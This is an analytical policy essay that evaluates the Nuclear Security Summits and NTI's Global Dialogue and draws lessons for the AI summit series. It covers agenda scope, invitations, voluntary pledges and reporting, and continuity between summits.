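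CSIS also argues that involving leaders drew nuclear security into the dispute over disarmament, which it had largely escaped while it was a technical matter for lower-level officials. At the summits, several countries pushed for stronger language on disarmament, and in 2012 they held up agreement on the communiqué until the final days. The organisers only partly succeeded in keeping the two subjects apart. Holgate sees the same obstacle today, because some non-aligned countries regard nuclear security as a favour to the West or believe that disarmament would remove the terrorist threat. CSIS accepts that the summits did not cause the push for disarmament, so keeping leaders out might only have delayed the argument.

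The guest list also caused resentment. US officials planned for about 20 countries but ended up with 47. Bulgaria wanted to attend but was not invited, and Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon had to wait for the second summit. CSIS concludes that the group became too large for intimate discussion while still offending those left out. It adds that inviting more countries would have done little harm, because the most substantial promises were in the gift baskets. Rohlfing's case for the baskets supports this point, since willing countries could go ahead whoever else attended.

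Holgate argues that the limited list helped the summits avoid the paralysis common in international organisations. All four summits produced a communiqué, whereas the IAEA's 2024 conference, which was open to all members, failed to produce a declaration. But the joint statements at that conference suggest that baskets can work in a larger meeting. Holgate and CSIS also disagree about whether the summits worsened relations with developing countries. She thinks the divide may have narrowed slightly during the summits and widened afterwards, but neither account measures it.

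### The Dialogue since 2016

The Global Dialogue outlasted both the summits and the Contact Group. NTI and the participants decided to continue it after 2016, and they discussed the upcoming treaty review at every meeting from then until 2021. NTI also gave negotiators of the 2020 ministerial declaration a list of options and a chart comparing earlier texts. NTI says several of the Dialogue's ideas appeared in the declaration.

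When the pandemic stopped travel, NTI moved the meetings online, which made it easier to include more countries. In the first half of 2021 it held six regional meetings on the treaty: two for Africa, two for Latin America, one for the Asia-Pacific and one for the Middle East and Central Asia. A June workshop for Latin America covered how to prosecute crimes under the treaty, according to NTI's *Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Convenes Regional Workshops*. NTI credits the regional meetings with helping delegations prepare for the 2022 review.

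Participants in the 17th meeting, in 2024, planned for "successful outcomes" at that year's IAEA conference, which ended without a declaration. The 18th, in Addis Ababa on 8–11 July 2025, was the first in Africa and brought together more than 30 people from 22 countries. They worked on recommendations for the IAEA's revision of its main security guidelines and on the 2027 treaty review, according to NTI's *Participants in 18th Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities Sound the Alarm*. In a poll, many said they were highly concerned about the likelihood of nuclear terrorism within five years. NTI's summary of the poll gives no figures, and people who attend such meetings probably take the threat more seriously than most officials.

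In 2026 NTI held regional dialogues for Asia, in Osaka in February, and for Africa, in Franschhoek, South Africa, in March. NTI says in *Risky Business* that regional groups can continue to advance ideas when global talks stall. It now wants meetings to produce action plans and toolkits, whereas the Dialogue originally prepared proposals for presidents and prime ministers.

### NTI's five lessons

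In its 2023 history, NTI drew five lessons from the Dialogue's first ten years:

- Progress depends on steady leadership.
- Governments need to stay vigilant between major meetings.
- Cooperation achieves more when it includes a wider range of countries and groups.
- Ambitious new approaches are essential.
- Governments need the help of civil society.

The evidence is strongest for the lesson about leadership. Countries gave up material faster while leaders were meeting, and officials working through the Contact Group could not keep up that pace. Yet even with leaders involved, progress on core protection had stalled by 2016. The evidence on work between meetings is mixed. Years of preparation preceded the successful treaty review, but NTI and its participants also prepared for the less successful 2024 conference.

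The summits provide little evidence for the lesson about including more countries and groups. They achieved most of their results with a restricted guest list, and NTI's evidence for inclusion is largely better wording in declarations and livelier discussion. Wider support may still be necessary in the future as more countries build reactors. The lesson about new approaches mainly describes NTI's own method, which produced both the HEU basket and the proposals on plutonium and military material that made no progress.

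Civil society has clearly supplied ideas. Tobey traces the goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years, which Obama announced in Prague, to Bunn and a colleague, Anthony Wier. But governments decide what to do with them. At several Dialogue meetings, sherpas and academics discussed the principle that leaders cannot delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. US officials adopted this principle and tried to put it into the 2016 communiqué, but after negotiations with other governments, only the sentence "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility" remained.

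## What the nuclear summits can teach the AI summits

In 2023 governments began a series of summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers have faced much the same questions as Holgate's group did in 2009, including whom to invite and what to ask of them. Yet direct comparisons of the two series are hard to find, either from NTI and its leaders or from researchers on AI governance. Rohlfing recommended gift baskets to other diplomats in 2016, but gave climate change and arms control as examples. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (2024) has a chapter on the security summits, but it proposes summits on disarmament. NTI has also published on AI, but in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine what AI means for the security of nuclear material.

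AI researchers have drawn widely on nuclear history other than the summits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so, on subjects ranging from international security to domestic safety rules. But *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a detailed plan for reforming the AI summits, takes its models from groups such as the G7 and G20 and from the UN climate conferences. Lessons from the nuclear summits must therefore mostly be inferred from what happened at the nuclear and AI summits, although AI researchers have sometimes reached the same advice without drawing on the nuclear summits.

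### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain called the first AI summit to discuss the safety of the most capable systems, and South Korea and Britain kept the group small for the second. France then widened both the guest list and the subject, and India widened them further. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports more than 300,000 registrations for the New Delhi summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU supported the New Delhi declaration, while Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the United States joined 91 other countries and organisations in supporting it.

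| Summit | Participants | Main result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 27 invited countries and the EU | Declaration on AI safety; a scientific report commissioned | Risks of advanced AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The same group | Safety commitments from 16 AI developers | Advanced AI, including its benefits |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 90 countries expected | Statement that the US and Britain did not join | Jobs, culture, public goods, trust, global governance |
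| New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 20 heads of government | Declaration with about 90 supporters, including the US and China | Seven themes, including skills and wider access |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet known | Planned | Prosperity through AI; trustworthy and safe use |

The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the Geneva summit, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

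### How broad to make the subject

The nuclear organisers focused on a single problem, the theft of weapons-usable material, and officials could bring specific projects, such as converting a reactor. AI summits now cover so much that Chatham House, a London research institute, expected little from the New Delhi meeting. Its *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the meeting "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas".

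Velasco and colleagues anticipated this. They proposed two tracks, one on governing advanced AI and another, run by the host, on how AI can serve the public interest. As evidence for a clear scope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The nuclear summits are further evidence, though their narrow agenda meant that leaders barely discussed military stocks. Diplomats have partly filled the equivalent gap in AI by holding separate summits on military AI.

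A narrow AI summit would have trouble getting governments to keep attending. In July 2026 the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states that has no connection with NTI's Dialogue. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most others put safety first. Many leaders came to the nuclear summits for Obama's sake, and AI summits can't count on a host with that appeal. The second track would at least give governments with other priorities a reason to come.

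### Whom to invite

The organisers of the nuclear summits invited countries that together held nearly all the nuclear material. Choosing countries by their share of AI computing power would give a far smaller group. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

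Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 members for the core track, including both of those countries, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. The leading companies could attend as observers. Members would be admitted on criteria such as national AI capabilities and legal authority over leading developers, and the criteria would be reviewed periodically. Such criteria might have spared the nuclear organisers some of the resentment over their invitations. They would also give excluded countries a way to join, which matters because the resentment lasted. CSIS found in 2018 that only countries that had attended the nuclear summits had signed the IAEA circulars based on them.

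Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, participants in a discussion reported in GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* warned that it might be the only chance to include China, because the G7 and similar groups would leave China out by default. China has kept attending, but IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the Chinese delegation was smaller and quieter in New Delhi than in Paris, and suggests that the Chinese New Year may have been one reason. Meanwhile, China and the United States are each building their own groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI.

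Russia's boycott is an obvious warning. The American refusal in Paris was less final, since the United States endorsed the next declaration a year later. But that declaration required little, so its wide support is weak evidence that the two powers would accept firmer promises.

### One statement or many pledges

In November 2024, four researchers at the Center for a New American Security in Washington advised the French hosts of the next AI summit not to negotiate a single consensus statement. *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* (Depp, Egan and colleagues, 2024) called instead for "specific, verifiable policy actions for each state to take". The thinking behind house gifts was similar, and the experience of the nuclear summits supports it. Ukraine's uranium left the country because of a national pledge with a deadline, while the communiqué of the same summit only encouraged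 countries to use less.

The New Delhi summit produced something like the nuclear summits' gift baskets. Twenty-two countries signed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, and thirteen companies made "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", according to Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026). Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports concern that new charters and coalitions duplicate existing ones and that earlier summits lacked follow-through, which critics also said of the nuclear baskets.

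Whether voluntary pledges work for AI depends on what is pledged. Tobey argued that a country gains from securing its own uranium even if nobody else does. The same is true of protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that a thief would need to copy the model. It is probably also true of testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. But a government that makes its developers slow down may let a rival take the lead. A pledge to slow down would need the leading countries to sign, as the plutonium basket did.

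### Checking what became of the pledges

The best evidence on AI companies' promises concerns eight commitments they made to the White House rather than at a summit. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments overlap with those that developers made in Seoul, which, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), include protecting model weights and "red-team" testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

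Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

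The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That last result is surprising if companies benefit from guarding their own models, but a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences, and they had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also do little model development. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway, and the nuclear pledge counts have the same problem.

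Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House created no way to monitor what companies did. Among other remedies, they propose that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing its actions under every commitment.

The date of the next nuclear summit served partly as a deadline for showing progress, and nearly all the countries published progress reports. Reporting seems to have declined once leaders stopped meeting. Holgate cites NTI's 2023 Index, in which only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their progress in the previous two years. The Index doesn't cover exactly the same countries as the summits, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the decline.

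AI summit organisers have at least once set a date for participants to report back. In Seoul, governments got companies to promise to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues had urged the organisers to use the Seoul meeting to show what had happened since Bletchley Park. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI said in *Building Momentum* that it would track promises from all the summits so far.

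The nuclear organisers also made the mistake of proposing a common reporting template only after countries had made their first pledges, and the countries refused it. AI hosts could avoid this by making the report part of the pledge. A company or government that wants the publicity of signing would then also have to agree to report. Some would refuse to sign on those terms, but a shorter list of pledges that outsiders can check would be more useful than the present one.

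### Keeping the work going between summits

Velasco and colleagues wanted a small permanent staff to serve successive hosts, each of whom would otherwise start afresh. Governments would choose hosts two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits to check progress.

Little of this has happened. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July, notes that governments have announced hosts through 2028. But the secretariat is still ad hoc, each host still sets its own agenda, and the update repeats most of the original recommendations.

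The nuclear summits had no permanent secretariat either, but they had a White House team that worked on all four. The Contact Group's decline is a reason to be cautious about interim meetings. The treaty review and bodies with their own job were more durable. Holgate's example is the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a professional organisation whose membership keeps growing. Holgate writes that the pledges companies made at industry meetings alongside the summits "appear forgotten". That should concern the organisers of the AI summits, because company pledges are among those summits' main results.

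No treaty requires another AI summit, and every body that could take on the summits' work has drawbacks. The network of government AI safety institutes had nine countries and the EU as members in early 2025, but not China. The UN forum includes all countries, but its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year term and has declined to recommend policies, to avoid politicising its findings. A permanent summit staff would be a modest addition, and the nuclear experience suggests that it would help only if governments also gave it a specific task, such as collecting the reports on past pledges.

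### Where the comparison breaks down

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for particular sectors. They are criticizing comparisons with the non-proliferation system, which is far more ambitious than a series of voluntary summits, but several of the underlying differences between nuclear technology and AI also matter when comparing summits.

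Inspectors can weigh uranium, and states hold most of it, so a president can order a state laboratory to ship its fuel abroad. Companies build advanced AI, so a government has to persuade them or pass a law. The closest AI equivalent to a material that inspectors can measure is computing power. Depp and colleagues want governments to decide which models need closer scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. They also want more research on how developers could prove what they are doing with their computers without giving away secrets, which means that reliable checks of this kind are not yet ready. The gains in AI are also less permanent, because a developer has to test each new model, whereas a country that has given up its HEU has removed that risk.

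As Holgate noted, the nuclear remedies were already known, but researchers do not yet have dependable methods for making the most capable AI systems safe. According to Depp and colleagues, even the results of safety tests can change with small adjustments to the method, and it is often unclear what to conclude from them. The UN panel likewise found that reliable methods of control were lagging behind what AI systems can do. Leaders therefore can't simply approve a known solution, as they can with a delayed reactor conversion, but they could still pay for research, give outside testers access to models and agree to share reports of accidents.

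Timing is another problem. The nuclear summits were two years apart, which suited projects that took years. The UN panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between five and sixteen times in the sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. The gaps between AI summits have also been getting longer, from about six months after Bletchley Park to nine after Seoul and twelve after Paris. The more frequent technical meetings that Velasco and colleagues propose would help. Pledges could also require a company to act whenever it releases a major new model, instead of by a certain summit.

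Finally, the leading countries are competing over AI itself. The United States and Russia were rivals too, but neither stood to gain if terrorists stole the other's plutonium. Leicht argues in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China will govern the technology at home and resist outside attempts to control its pace. Chatham House also considers a global agreement impossible without them. In 2016, Rohlfing was more hopeful about absent powers, pointing out that France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty decades after other countries had negotiated it. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because two countries have about 90 percent of the relevant computing power.

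Given these objections, summits are unlikely to slow the race between the leading developers, and a count of pledges would mean even less than it did for nuclear security. The objections affect the advice on reporting least, because a signatory can be asked to show by a fixed date what it has done even when there is no material to count and no complete solution. Separate pledges also remain useful for steps that benefit whoever takes them, such as protecting models from theft. A small core group makes sense only if it includes both the United States and China.

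### Does AI need a forum like NTI's?

AI already has plenty of unofficial meetings. *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), by The Future Society, reports that 140 leaders and experts attended the Athens Roundtable in London in December 2025. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, for which Tanner and colleagues wrote their account of the 2026 summits, forbids attributing remarks to a speaker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* describes workshops that brought officials from France, Japan and Singapore together with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

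Some of these meetings have direct links to the summits. India's technology ministry gave official pre-summit status to a closed meeting in New Delhi that the Oxford group organised with two Indian research institutes, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025). Representatives of earlier summits' organisers also took part in the workshop behind the 2025 reform plan. The plan raises the same question of closeness as NTI's ties to the White House, because two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind and it recommends a place for leading AI companies in the core track. Individual authors did not have to agree with every recommendation.

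NTI's forum differed in repeatedly bringing together many of the officials preparing the next summit. Its method resembled the one Chatham House recommends for AI, in which experts develop solutions in smaller or regional meetings and bring them to the big gatherings later. The method has limits, as NTI found with military material.

A new organisation is probably unnecessary. Switzerland is planning a "Road to Geneva" series of events before the 2027 summit, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Open consultations are good for collecting views, but officials can't easily use them to admit what their governments will not accept. The Swiss could add a small closed group to the series and invite the officials who ran the New Delhi summit, those preparing the 2028 one, and safety staff from the main American and Chinese developers.
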